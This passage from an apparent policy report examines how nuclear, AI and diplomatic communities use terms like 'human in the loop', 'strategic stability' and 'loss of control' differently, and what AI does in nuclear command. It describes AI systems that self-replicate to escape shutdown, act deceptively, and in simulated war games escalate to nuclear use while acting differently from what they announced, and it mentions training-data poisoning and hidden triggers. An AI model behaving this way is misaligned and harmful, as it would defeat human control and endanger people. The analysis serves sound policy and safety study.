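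The trouble begins when the two sides disagree about *p*. Suppose A has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 0.8, while the rival still believes in 0.5. A will now refuse anything below 0.7, and the rival will offer no more than 0.6. It seems that A could fix this by telling the truth. But a weaker A would make the same claim in order to get a better deal, so the rival has no reason to believe it. And if A proves the claim by revealing the weapon, the rival may find a defense against it. Fearon's conclusion is that rational leaders can go to war because each has private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. (He also describes a second cause, in which neither side can trust the other to keep a bargain later.)

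Glossaries and joint seminars do not remove that incentive. They could even help a bluffer learn which words the other side's experts find convincing. The objection is especially strong for military AI. A state that can find submarines with new software cannot convince others of this without revealing how it finds them, and a state that cannot find them may still benefit from the suspicion that it can.

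The events of 1983 fit Fearon's argument well. In June the Soviet leader, Andropov, warned the American envoy Averell Harriman that the two countries were moving toward a "red line" of nuclear war through miscalculation, according to the National Security Archive (2013). A frightened leader would have given that warning, but so would one who wanted to stop the new missiles in Europe. Reagan asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or whether the "huffing and puffing" was propaganda (National Security Archive, 2013). Some American analysts believed the Soviets wanted their military moves to be seen, to push Washington toward a softer line. Better translators on either side would not have answered Reagan's question, because the words were clear and the doubt was about the motive. Odom and Shulman had disagreed over Brezhnev's letter for the same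 reason.

Fearon's objection, that leaders who understand each other's words might still have good reason to disbelieve them, has limits. In October 1962 Washington wanted the submarine captains to understand the signal, and the captains would have been glad to know it. Norway gained nothing by surprising Russian radar crews. When both sides want a fact to be shared, neither has an incentive to lie about it, and the remaining problems are practical, such as who forwards the letter. Some facts are also easy to check. If a state gives notice of the time, place and direction of a rocket launch, the receiver can check it within minutes on its own radar, so a state that used such notices to deceive would soon lose the benefit of them.

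India's missile falls between the two kinds. India had good reason to want Pakistan to know that the launch was an accident, but a government that had fired on purpose, to test Pakistan's air defenses, would also have called it an accident. Participants in the 2026 exercise in Geneva had the same difficulty when communications between their fictional nuclear states broke down, and they became increasingly unable to tell deliberate deception from technical failure. A call on the night of March 9 would not have proved India's good faith, but it would have been better evidence than a statement two days later. Pakistan could have compared the caller's account with its own radar track right away, and an Indian government with something to hide would have had much less time to prepare a story.

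## Words that each community uses differently, and how to write a glossary

A call from India on the night of March 9 would have helped only if the Pakistani officer who answered had understood the words as the caller meant them. Governments have misread each other's words even with far more time to think. In the 2000s, some American analysts doubted China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and they searched Chinese military writing for exceptions. According to Chatham House, a London think tank, they worked from poor translations, mistook unreliable news stories for official positions, and came to assume that the defense ministry had secretly altered the promise. A more famous case dates from 1945, when Japan's prime minister answered the Allied surrender terms with the word *mokusatsu*, which can mean "no comment" or "treat with silent contempt". The Americans took it to mean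 contempt, but the case is weaker evidence because nobody knows whether this affected the decision to drop the atomic bombs.

The main public attempt to prevent such misreadings in military AI is a pair of glossaries. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have held Track 2 talks on AI and national security. The participants found early on that they had no shared definitions, so each team wrote its own. The American list is Brookings (2024), published on August 30, and the Chinese list is Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024).

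Both lists sort meanings by country. But an American missile officer and an American software engineer can also misread each other, so the table below sorts meanings by profession. It gives the usual meanings, though individuals vary.

| Term | Nuclear | AI | Diplomatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A person decides whether to launch | A person approves or checks some of a system's work | A pledge that governments can make without describing their systems |
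| Control | Directing forces on a commander's authority | The ability to steer, correct or shut down a system | Limits on weapons, or a state's legal responsibility for a group |
| Strategic stability | Nobody gains by striking first or racing to build more | Rarely used; "stability" means that a system behaves consistently | A relationship between rivals that is not getting worse |
| Confidence | A warning crew's formal rating of a threat | A number that a model attaches to its output | Trust between governments |
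| Safety and security | No accidental detonation; no theft or unauthorized use | No harm from the system itself; no theft or tampering | Protection of the state |
| Deterrence | Preventing an attack by threatening retaliation | Discouraging hackers and misuse | Depends on the country |
| Verification | Checking a warning against another sensor | Testing that a system meets its specification | Checking that another state keeps an agreement |

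### Human in the loop

AI engineers say a human is "in the loop" when a person approves an AI agent's actions, samples its output for errors, or labels the data it learns from. An engineer can therefore easily keep a promise that "a human is always in the loop," but a nuclear officer who hears it is likely to picture a president deciding whether to launch.

The United States, Russia, China, France and Britain all accept that humans should stay in the loop on nuclear decisions. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, compared their positions for the European Leadership Network and could not tell how far their interpretations overlapped. The United States was the clearest, holding that a person makes the final decision. Chinese official texts stressed the human role in using weapons but did not address AI in nuclear systems, and Russia was vaguer still about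 how much human control it wanted. All five saw uses for AI in early warning and decision support, and Russian specialists had discussed using it to help transmit launch orders semi-automatically.

A government can promise to keep a human in the loop and still automate much of the analysis behind a decision. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026), a study of Russian nuclear thinking, quotes researchers at a Russian Defense Ministry center who wrote in 2021 that decisions about strategic nuclear forces needed support from AI. In their account, AI would analyze the changing situation and officials would make the final decision. An American diplomat who learns that Russia keeps a human in the loop knows that an official would give the order, but not whether a person or a program would tell that official that an attack was under way.

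### What the November 2024 statement leaves open

Two months after Biden and Xi made their statement in Lima, Peru, on human control of nuclear use, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams discussed it at a public event, transcribed in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation pays for the talks, described the statement as an agreement to put in place a safe, human system for nuclear use, and he traced it to the glossary. Colin Kahl, who leads the American team, said more carefully that the dialogue had found agreement on the aim and that the presidents had endorsed the principle. Forrest's version is hard to defend, because the presidents promised no system and American officials were working on the statement long before the glossary came out.

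The statement covers one decision but not the work that leads up to it. Software could merge satellite and radar data, classify a launch as an attack, and rank three responses, and the president could pick the top one within a minute. A person would have made that decision, but whether a person controlled it depends on how "control" is defined.

The American experts list three requirements for "meaningful human control". Operators must make informed, conscious decisions. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to judge whether the action is lawful. The weapon must be tested and its operators trained. A president who gets a one-minute briefing might not meet the first two requirements, and the same might have been true in 1980, long before modern AI.

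The Chinese experts ask for human confirmation at critical points, such as when verifying the target and just before a strike, so that nobody relies only on sensors or an autonomous system. The president in the example confirms the strike, but if no officer has compared the software's rating with the sensors, nobody has confirmed the target. The Chinese list also includes "controllability" as another name for human control, meaning that people must be able to suspend or terminate what an AI system does. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile, so in a nuclear case this test could only apply before launch.

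Neither text explains what the two presidents meant. The Chinese experts note that scholars developed the term "meaningful human control" and that it is not an official military term. The American entry comes from a primer by the scholars Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, while the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

"Control" is also ambiguous on its own. In American military usage, command is the authority to tell someone what to do, and control is the act of telling them. According to the American list, the people or systems that carry out control often lack that authority. A literal-minded officer could therefore take "humans maintain control" to mean that people pass on the orders, while an AI engineer would take it to mean that people can stop the machine.

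The American and Chinese experts also use "autonomous weapon" differently. For the American experts, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can override it. The Chinese list repeats a 2022 Chinese government paper that calls an autonomous weapon "unacceptable" if it has at least five features, including no human intervention during the entire mission and no means of stopping it. A drone that selects and attacks targets itself, but that its operator can call off, meets the American definition of autonomous without being "unacceptable" in the Chinese sense, so a joint promise to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons in that sense would not cover it.

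### Strategic stability

"Strategic stability" has never had only its narrow nuclear meaning. In March 2025 the American experts defined it as an impermanent condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to start using military force against the other. This definition covers conventional war, which the narrow sense leaves out. In *Engaging China on Strategic Stability and Mutual Vulnerability*, Perkovich (2022) observed that neither government had defined what it might mean by stability. He drafted definitions himself so that both could criticize them without recrimination.

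In 2026 the United States and China adopted the phrase "strategic stability" in a much broader sense. After President Trump visited Beijing in May, the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) reported an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The wording came from China. Rust (2026) explains in *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations* that Xi meant a relationship of cooperation, limited competition and manageable differences. Davenport (2026) writes in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* that the phrase "speaks as much to politics and economics" as to the military balance.

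The two governments do not agree on the broad meaning either. According to Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, Foreign Minister Wang Yi's account of the summit linked stability to respect for China's core interests and to the three joint communiqués issued since 1972, in which Taiwan is a central subject. The White House fact sheet did not mention Taiwan. When Xi came to Washington in September, the leaders again applied the phrase to the whole relationship, according to People's Daily Online's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026). The Chinese account now based it on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", whereas the American text in May had included only fairness and reciprocity.

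*Why US and China are struggling to reach a consensus* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes Wu Xinbo, a scholar at Fudan University, who warned at a Beijing forum in July that "there will be no strategic stability" if Washington resumed arms sales to Taiwan. A diplomat who has followed the summits will take this as a threat to the relationship between the two countries. A nuclear planner who knows only the older meaning of "strategic stability" could think it means that one side is about to gain from striking first.

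Chinese experts worry that Golden Dome, the planned American missile defense, threatens their country's ability to retaliate, which is a concern about strategic stability in the narrow, nuclear sense. If an American official replied that strategic stability was in good shape, meaning that the trade talks were going well, the reply would seem to dismiss that worry. Rust hopes that the broad agreement will make a nuclear one easier to reach. It could, but it also lets either government say that it has already dealt with strategic stability. Anyone who means the nuclear sense would do better to say "neither side gains by striking first".

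### Confidence and verification

"High confidence" means different things in different communities. When a warning crew formally reports high confidence, staff must notify the president. An AI model's confidence is a number, which means little until someone has checked how often the model was right at that score on similar data. Engineers call this check calibration. In American intelligence reports, high confidence describes the quality of the sources and reasoning, not how likely the event is. Diplomats mostly meet the word in "confidence-building measures", whose Chinese name translates as measures to build trust. The safest habit is never to pass the word on without saying what it is based on. For example, "The software scored this 0.95, and we have never tested it on a real launch" is more useful to a duty officer than "high confidence".

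Two delegations could agree that "both sides will verify their AI systems before deployment" and mean different things by "verify." The Chinese list places "verification and validation" between development and deployment in an AI system's life. In this sense, each country tests its own software without outsiders present. An arms control official would expect foreign inspectors, or at least evidence that foreigners could examine. Because of this misunderstanding, the delegations could later accuse each other of cheating. Lu Chuanying, a member of the Chinese team, described a similar problem in talks on cyberspace. States had promised to behave responsibly, nobody could verify that they did, and they ended up accusing one another.

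The most dangerous phrase may be "the target is confirmed". In the Chinese list, "target confirmation" means that the AI system checks the target's identity and confirms that the laws of war permit an attack on it. But in the same list's entry on meaningful human control, humans confirm the target. The nearest American entries, "positive identification" and "target validation", do not specify whether a person or a machine does this. An officer who hears the phrase therefore has to ask who or what confirmed the target.

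### Words that change in translation

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. Tsinghua CISS's bilingual *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) translates it as "safe" when it describes technology and "security" when it describes peace between nations. The glossary cites a government document as the AI Safety Governance Framework, but "AI Security Governance Framework" would be an equally accurate translation. The English version of a 2024 list by the translators' colleagues says AI should develop "on the premise of ensuring social security", which an American will take to mean a pension scheme.

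The difference between "safety" and "security" matters in English. Nuclear safety staff work to prevent accidents, while nuclear security staff work to stop thieves and saboteurs. At an AI company, a safety researcher studies what a model might do by itself, and a security engineer keeps intruders away from the model's weights. If Chinese officials propose talks on AI *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, American officials have to find out which specialists to send. It helps to ask for an example of the harm the speaker has in mind, since "a hacker alters the warning software" is easy to translate.

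"Strategic deterrence" and the Russian term it translates, *strategicheskoe sderzhivanie*, have different meanings. An American who reads that Russia "will continue its strategic deterrence measures" may think of missiles kept ready but not used. Zatsepina explains that the Russian term is closer to strategic restraining or holding back. It covers military and nonmilitary measures in peace and war, and the specialists Zatsepina cites think it implies preventive action. A Russian officer could therefore regard a cyber operation or a sudden military exercise as deterrence, while an American counterpart concluded that deterrence was breaking down.

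Chinese military textbooks use *weishe*, usually translated as "deterrence", both for stopping an opponent from acting and for making it act. American strategists have a separate word, compellence, for making an opponent act. A Chinese promise to "strengthen deterrence" in the Taiwan Strait might therefore include pressure on Taipei to give something up.

Zatsepina also argues that AI systems built around one country's idea of deterrence will misread another country's signals, and do so faster than people would. This may be right, but the article is openly conceptual and makes no claims about which AI systems Russia has installed, so its argument about AI has much less evidence behind it than its account of the words.

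### The procedure

**Glossary terms are best collected from records of real meetings.** The Brookings and Tsinghua experts nominated terms themselves. At their Munich session in February 2025, both sides proposed 20 and then defined nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). People tend to nominate words they already know are difficult. Neither of the 2024 lists has an entry for confidence, verification, deterrence, safety or security, and the American experts had not added one by January 2026. A better method is to go through transcripts and mark the places where an answer does not fit the question. Someone has to check the transcripts for errors first. The automated record of the January 2025 event has "humor in the loop" instead of "human in the loop" and "key nuclear atoms" instead of key nuclear terms.

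Each side should define the terms without seeing the other's draft, because otherwise people will make their definitions match out of politeness. In the early rounds of the dialogue that Chris Meserole helped to start at Brookings, each team wrote memos on how AI fails and circulated them before the meetings. Meserole thinks these memos were among the most useful things the teams did. Each side could see that the other understood the dangers, which weakened the argument for cutting corners to keep up with a reckless rival.

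It also matters who writes the glossary. The Chinese working group had 14 members, including two retired senior colonels and two specialists from the National University of Defense Technology, but none listed an AI company or the missile forces as an employer. A glossary for nuclear crises needs separate entries from a warning officer, an engineer and a diplomat from each country. Otherwise, its definitions can differ from how people in a field use the terms. For example, the American entry for "existential risk" sets the threshold at an event that permanently harms at least 20 percent of the world's population, or leaves half of the world's infrastructure or livable environment unusable, while many AI researchers use the term for human extinction or something equally final.

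**The definitions should be compared in both languages.** The Chinese team made this possible by publishing its list in both English and Chinese (Tsinghua CISS, *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果*, 2024). People who know both the subject and the languages should do the comparison, because some terms have no counterpart. The Chinese experts noted that the closest Chinese term to "chain of command" is "command relationship". For Americans, a "decision point" is a place and time at which a commander expects to make a key decision. The nearest Chinese concept is the decision itself, which the commander reaches by working out what a superior intends.

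A glossary should follow each pair of definitions with a sentence on who could misread the term and how. Neither published list does this, so readers have to open documents on two websites and find the differences themselves. The experts have discussed many of these differences in their meetings, but a duty officer on a night shift would not have heard those discussions.

**Both sides can test the entries on a scenario.** Each side reads the same short story, says whether the term applies, and says what it would do next. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of the dialogue's scenarios, took care that nobody could tell which country was which. The question about what to do next is essential because two sides could agree on a definition of "restraint" and still disagree about whether a particular move shows it. In War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move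 from Competition to Stability*, an organizer describes a Sino-American simulation in the 2010s. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a disputed area to reassure China, but the Chinese team thought the carrier was now ideally placed for combat. Chatham House suggests a simple test for ordinary meetings, in which each side afterwards writes down what it thinks they decided and the two compare notes.

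**A glossary should be revised, and every entry should be dated.** Brookings calls its glossary a living document. The American experts added nine terms on March 15, 2025, and one on January 20, 2026, making ten additions in under seventeen months. New official usage should also prompt a revision. The American entry for strategic stability predates both 2026 summits and would benefit from a second line.

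### "Loss of control", worked through

In January 2026 the American experts added the term "loss of control", meaning a context in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system. The possible causes they list include misalignment (a system pursuing goals its makers did not intend), deception, self-improvement and self-replication. An AI safety researcher would say something similar.

Li Qiang, a scholar of military law, wrote the Chinese entry, which Tsinghua CISS published in December 2025. He found no established Chinese definition of loss of control for AI, so he started from the ordinary meaning of control. He defines a system as out of control if it does not operate in line with the objectives people intended, or if people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. This is much wider than the American text because it includes systems that fail at their task while their operators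 keep full power to stop them.

Li then adds two special cases from Chinese policy documents. In one, an AI agent departs from its planned behavior, with unpredictable physical consequences. In the other, weapons knowledge spreads because AI models learn from texts that include the basic theory of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and extremists could use the models to learn how to make them. In this second case the model may be working perfectly, and the failure is in how governments keep weapons knowledge out of the wrong hands. The Chinese text uses different words for control of a machine (*kongzhi*) and control of dangerous knowledge (*guankong*), but the difference mostly disappears in English. The English version also warns of what may happen "without insufficient management", which reverses the meaning.

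Four events show how far the texts diverge.

| Event | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself to other computers and nobody can shut it down | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| A drone selects the wrong target and its operator calls it off | No | Probably, since the system did not do what people intended |
| Warning software reports an attack that is not taking place, and officers dismiss it | No | Probably, for the same reason |
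| Terrorists learn weapons design from a chatbot that its owner can switch off | No; Americans would call this misuse | Loss of control |

If China and the United States promised to tell each other about any loss of control, China might report the chatbot and expect to hear about false warnings, while an American office would be waiting for news of a runaway system. An American statement that there had been no loss of control that year could be true by the American definition and still sound like a lie in Beijing. The two teams have since discussed terrorist use directly. According to *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), they took it up in Munich in February 2026 as misuse by non-state actors. That label is much closer to how Americans classify the problem.

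Li's entry ends with two tests borrowed from international law, which would puzzle most engineers. Courts have used them to decide whether a state is responsible for an armed group that it supports. A state has "overall control" if it finances, trains or equips the group and also helps organize, coordinate or plan its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state gave direct orders for the acts in question. Li suggests that one could replace "armed group" with "AI system". A government that builds a drone swarm and plans its missions would then have overall control of the swarm, but effective control only of the strikes that it ordered.

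If an official said after an accident that "the swarm was not under our effective control", an engineer would be alarmed and picture drones that nobody could stop, while a lawyer would hear a government denying responsibility. Li offers the analogy only for reference and does not choose between the tests. The analogy fits awkwardly because courts developed the tests for groups of people with commanders and purposes of their own.

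The American list uses the word in yet another way, to describe a crisis rather than a machine. Its "out of control AI-powered military crisis" includes one in which a government deliberately uses a weapon that works as designed, but the governments involved have little confidence that they can tell which of their own actions will escalate the crisis. Chinese would normally use the same word, *shikong*, whether the crisis or the machine is out of control.

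### One list or two

In 2008 the US National Academies and a group of Chinese arms control scientists published an English-Chinese glossary of about a thousand nuclear security terms. It mainly settled which Chinese word matches which English one. The five nuclear powers had a harder task, because all five governments had to accept the wording of their joint glossary of key nuclear terms. They published a first edition in 2015. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of the Tsinghua center, said the 2022 edition took ten years of difficult discussions.

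Ten years may be a reasonable time to spend on a definition that inspectors will use to count warheads, because a treaty needs one meaning for each term. But that is too slow for AI. Nobody had built a modern large language model ten years before the Brookings and Tsinghua lists came out. A text that five governments can accept also tends to leave out whatever they disagree about, and an officer in a crisis needs to know about those disagreements.

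Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who joined the terminology group in September 2023, said the aim was to map where the two sides see risks differently and to understand why. On "meaningful human control", for instance, the experts compared the technical traditions and security cultures behind their definitions. Separate lists suited this work and were quick to produce, with the first pair coming out less than a year after Dong joined.

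There was also a political reason for having two lists. Dong argues elsewhere that assessing AI risk has turned into "strategic gamesmanship". In *人工智能的最大风险是什么?* (What Is the Greatest Risk of AI?), Dong notes that American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" makes Silicon Valley's companies both the danger and the necessary partners in controlling it. Europe talks about ethics and trustworthy AI, which suits its experience as a regulator, and China calls AI safety a global public good. If a definition brings advantages, countries will fight over what goes into a single list, but with two lists no side's definition has to prevail.

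The disadvantage of parallel lists is that the differences remain and people forget them. Forrest called the two lists "a common glossary". Xu (2025), in *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*, told China Daily readers that the experts had developed a "shared glossary" that provides "a common framework". Someone who knew the project only from that article would conclude that Washington and Beijing now mean the same thing by "loss of control", which is worse than having no glossary. Xiao cited the five powers' glossary as evidence that China and the United States could also reach consensus, so some participants may see the parallel lists as a first stage.

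### What unofficial definitions cannot do

The American experts say that none of their definitions is official, and that official policy overrides them. At the January 2025 event, Schneider said that nobody on the panel could speak for either country's military. She added that the United States had published policies on military AI, while the American team was still waiting for comparable public documents from China. A Chinese missile officer does not have to use words the way a Tsinghua professor does, and may never have seen the glossary.

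Experts also cannot hold presidents to a definition. Fourteen months after the American experts published their definition of strategic stability, the White House endorsed a phrase that means something else. At the September summit, the leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House account in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Neither glossary has an entry for "super intelligence".

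Unofficial lists can still tell a reader which questions to ask, but some entries are more authoritative than others. The American definition of an autonomous weapon quotes a Pentagon directive, and the Chinese account of unacceptable weapons comes from a paper that China submitted to the United Nations, so a negotiator can hold each government to that wording. The American definition of strategic stability is the experts' own. Li's entry on loss of control combines official and personal wording. The central definition and the legal analogy are his, while the passage on weapons knowledge comes from the Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework. A glossary for crisis use should show which wording is official in every entry, so that a duty officer does not mistake a scholar's phrasing for a government's position.

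## Facts that each community gets wrong about the others

Each of the three communities makes a few factual mistakes about the others that definitions cannot correct. Someone who had memorized both glossaries could still believe that a computer can launch American missiles on its own, because that is a mistake about how another profession's equipment works. Most of these mistakes are close to the truth, or were true a year or two ago, which helps them persist among well-informed people.

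### Where AI is in NC3 today

The United States has had AI in nuclear command for about fifty years, if older kinds of software count as AI. By the 1970s, its warning satellites used automated recognition to pick out a missile's infrared signature from background clutter (Hays 2026, *On the Precipice*). Much of today's warning software is similar. It detects a launch, works out the missile's path and sends the result to operators, who check it (Mishra and Reiner 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*). This software is rule-based, meaning engineers wrote the rules and the same input always produces the same output.

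Newer software surrounds this core. A NORAD tool called Pathfinder combines data, previously held in separate systems, from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. Other programs predict when equipment will fail, translate documents or help train operators. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes two projects that would go further. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that learns to use an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for a tool that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts miss.

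Public reporting does not make clear whether any large language model works inside NC3, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarizes a roundtable of thirty specialists. Participants thought much of the American system was too old to run modern AI. Hays finds that the United States has not explicitly decided to put AI at the points where people make critical nuclear decisions. In February 2026 a senior defense official told the Washington Post that the Pentagon was not considering any policy to let AI decide on nuclear use (reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*). In June, Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks that work on AI for NC3 continued in areas such as cybersecurity, although the Pentagon's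 main effort was elsewhere.

Much less is public about other countries. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. That is mildly reassuring, but a country is unlikely to reveal its most secret projects in published requests.

Experts who know all this still give opposite answers when asked whether there is AI in NC3, apparently because they define AI differently. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first big AI project, wrote for the Arms Control Association in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3. Mishra and Reiner's primer, published the same month, describes AI already at work there. Shanahan probably had newer, learning systems in mind. The Federation's report uses the term both ways a few pages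 apart. The roundtable summary counts rule-based programs as "classic AI", while the background paper for the same event explains that AI in NC3 generally means software that learns from data. An outsider will get a more useful answer by asking what job the software does, whether it learned that job from data, and who checks the result.

Shanahan worries more about AI in systems adjacent to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) than in NC3 itself. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reported that the American military was using Claude, Anthropic's language model, during the 2026 war on Iran. Until recently, Claude was the only AI model authorized for classified settings. A model that summarizes reports of troop movements is not part of NC3, but its summary can reach a president's advisers, who may not know that software wrote it. Shanahan therefore wants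 analysts to disclose any use of such models in assessments that support nuclear options.

### AI researchers and the machine that launches

An American nuclear launch requires an order from the president, and people carry out that order at each stage. Films have led many people, including AI researchers, to picture a single computer controlling the launch. In late 2024, Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in executing a president's launch order.

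The AI Frontiers essay argues that no government is likely to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. There is no data from real nuclear wars to train it on, and an enemy could feed it false inputs. Leaders do not give up their most important power, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission may order a launch. Militaries also have little to gain, since AI helps most with finding small, moving targets quickly, and planners choose most nuclear targets in advance.

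These are good reasons, but "never" is too strong. In the 1980s the Soviet Union partly automated the launch process with a system called Perimeter, which could pass on launch orders if an attack had destroyed the leadership, although a duty crew in a bunker still had to act. According to the Federation's background paper, some American analysts now want to delegate more nuclear decision-making to automated systems, though they are few and their view is not policy.

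A researcher who considers only the launch decision will miss other places where software already matters. Hays sorts possible uses of AI by how much harm a failure could do. Maintenance schedules and training simulators are low risk. Programs that rank incoming reports for a command center are medium risk, because they change what leaders know without anyone giving an order. The high-risk group includes launch without human approval, threat assessments from software whose workings nobody can inspect, and crisis advice that people treat as authoritative because they are short of time.

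### Simulated wars between language models

AI researchers' vivid results on how language models behave in simulated nuclear crises are easily mistaken for evidence about real command systems.

The first widely cited experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because its five language models all existed by 2023 and nobody would choose them for serious work now. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which one model played the governments of eight fictional countries for fourteen days. Each day, every country picked from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a full nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The simulations started from a calm world, an invasion or a cyberattack. Nuclear strikes were rare and came mostly from a raw version of GPT-4 that had not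 been trained to behave as a helpful assistant. One of its explanations was "We have it! Let's use it." But all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to build up arms against one another.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then acted, though not necessarily as announced. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used a battlefield nuclear weapon. All-out nuclear attacks on the other's homeland were rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever gave ground, even when losing.

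AI Frontiers reports that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", which sounds like 95 percent of decisions, but Payne's headline figure is the share of games in which this happened at least once, and a game had many turns.

The results also depend on the rules. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a time limit but escalated sharply when there was a deadline. The models had no staff to argue with, no ambassador to call and no voters, and they could not be killed. Twenty-one games among three models is a small sample, and newer models have since overtaken all three. Payne does not think anyone is about to give a machine control of nuclear missiles. The games show that some models treat nuclear weapons as ordinary tools when playing a head of state trying to win a contest, but they did not test what a warning center would do with a model's advice.

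Whether a model's advice would sway a leader's decision to launch nuclear weapons deserves more attention than it gets. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, told the Washington Post that a model's preference for launching could influence the person who decides. According to AI Frontiers, leaders would not follow a machine against their own judgment. But leaders short of time tend to adopt the first idea they hear, and it could easily come from a staff officer's AI tool. An experiment could test this by having officers make the decisions and varying whether a model drafts their options. Games between models cannot replace such an experiment because no person makes the decisions in them.

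### Nuclear experts: old automation and old news

Nuclear staff have decades of experience with automation, which can mislead them about newer software. Participants at the Federation's roundtable listed early warning among the low-stakes uses of AI because rule-based software already merges the data there. They were more worried about models that generate text and images. But machine-learning software can fail quite differently from the old programs, even when it does the same warning job.

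Suppose a rule-based program reports a launch whenever an infrared spot exceeds a set brightness and keeps getting brighter for a set number of seconds. If it mistakes sunlight on high clouds for missiles, as a Soviet system did in September 1983, an engineer can find the rule that misfired and change it without altering the others. A machine-learning program has no such rule. Its developers show it thousands of examples and adjust millions of numbers until its answers match theirs. If it reports sunlight as a launch, they add examples of sunlight and retrain it, but the new version may now fail on something the old one got right. Testers then have to start over, and they can only ever test a sample of what might appear in the sky.

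The Federation's background paper lists further weaknesses of learning systems that rule-based programs mostly lack. Changes to the input that are too small for a person to notice can fool a learning system. An attacker can also slip bad examples into its training data, or plant a hidden trigger that changes its behavior later.

Another common error is to rely on what was true of AI a year ago. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules players have to work out for themselves. People could solve all of them, but the best AI models scored under 1 percent. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard version, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. If a nuclear officer heard in a spring briefing that AI cannot cope with unfamiliar rules, that was accurate at the time but wrong by the end of the year.

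A model's puzzle score is a poor guide to its performance in missile warning, where a system may encounter only one real attack and must not raise false alarms. Shanahan's judgment in September 2025 that language models were too brittle and opaque for nuclear intelligence work may still be right, but anyone repeating it in December 2026 should have newer evidence, because vendors now offer different models. Mishra and Reiner's primer needs the same care because it deliberately covers only narrow tools, each built for one task. A planner who reads nothing else will understand NC3 as it was in 2025 but have a poor picture of what vendors now sell.

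### A person in the chain

Strategic Command told Congress in 2025 that a human would stay in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. This covers telling the president what is happening as well as carrying out a launch order. A person in the loop may still simply agree with the machine because of automation bias, yet many nuclear experts think the commitment settles the matter.

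In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had student volunteers fly a simple simulated aircraft and watch its gauges for certain events. Half of them had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students using it noticed the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it in about two-thirds of cases, even though the gauges contradicted it and they knew the gauges were reliable.

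The participants were students in a laboratory, and a warning crew has more training and much more at stake. A larger study suggests that overreliance on AI does not fall steadily as people learn more about it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human analyst or from AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly wary of it. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. If officers behave in the same way, a half-day introduction to AI could make a watch team more likely to trust it too much.

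Officers can also err by doubting a machine that is right. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Hays cites the case as a warning against acting too fast to cross-check information. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's computers had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending. Humans were in the loop, but they were under stress and expecting an attack. The skeptical NC3 operators whom Philip Reiner met might make the same mistake.

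Hays concludes that designers should build the human role into the equipment. A screen could show a leader several options, including diplomatic ones, and their trade-offs, instead of the conventional yes-or-no choice. Participants at the Federation's roundtable added that faster analysis, which is meant to give leaders more time to think, may encourage them and their rivals to decide sooner. They also noted that a government can gain decision time by other means, such as changing its doctrine, and that nobody has compared the risks of these approaches.

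### Diplomats and the weapon that cannot be counted

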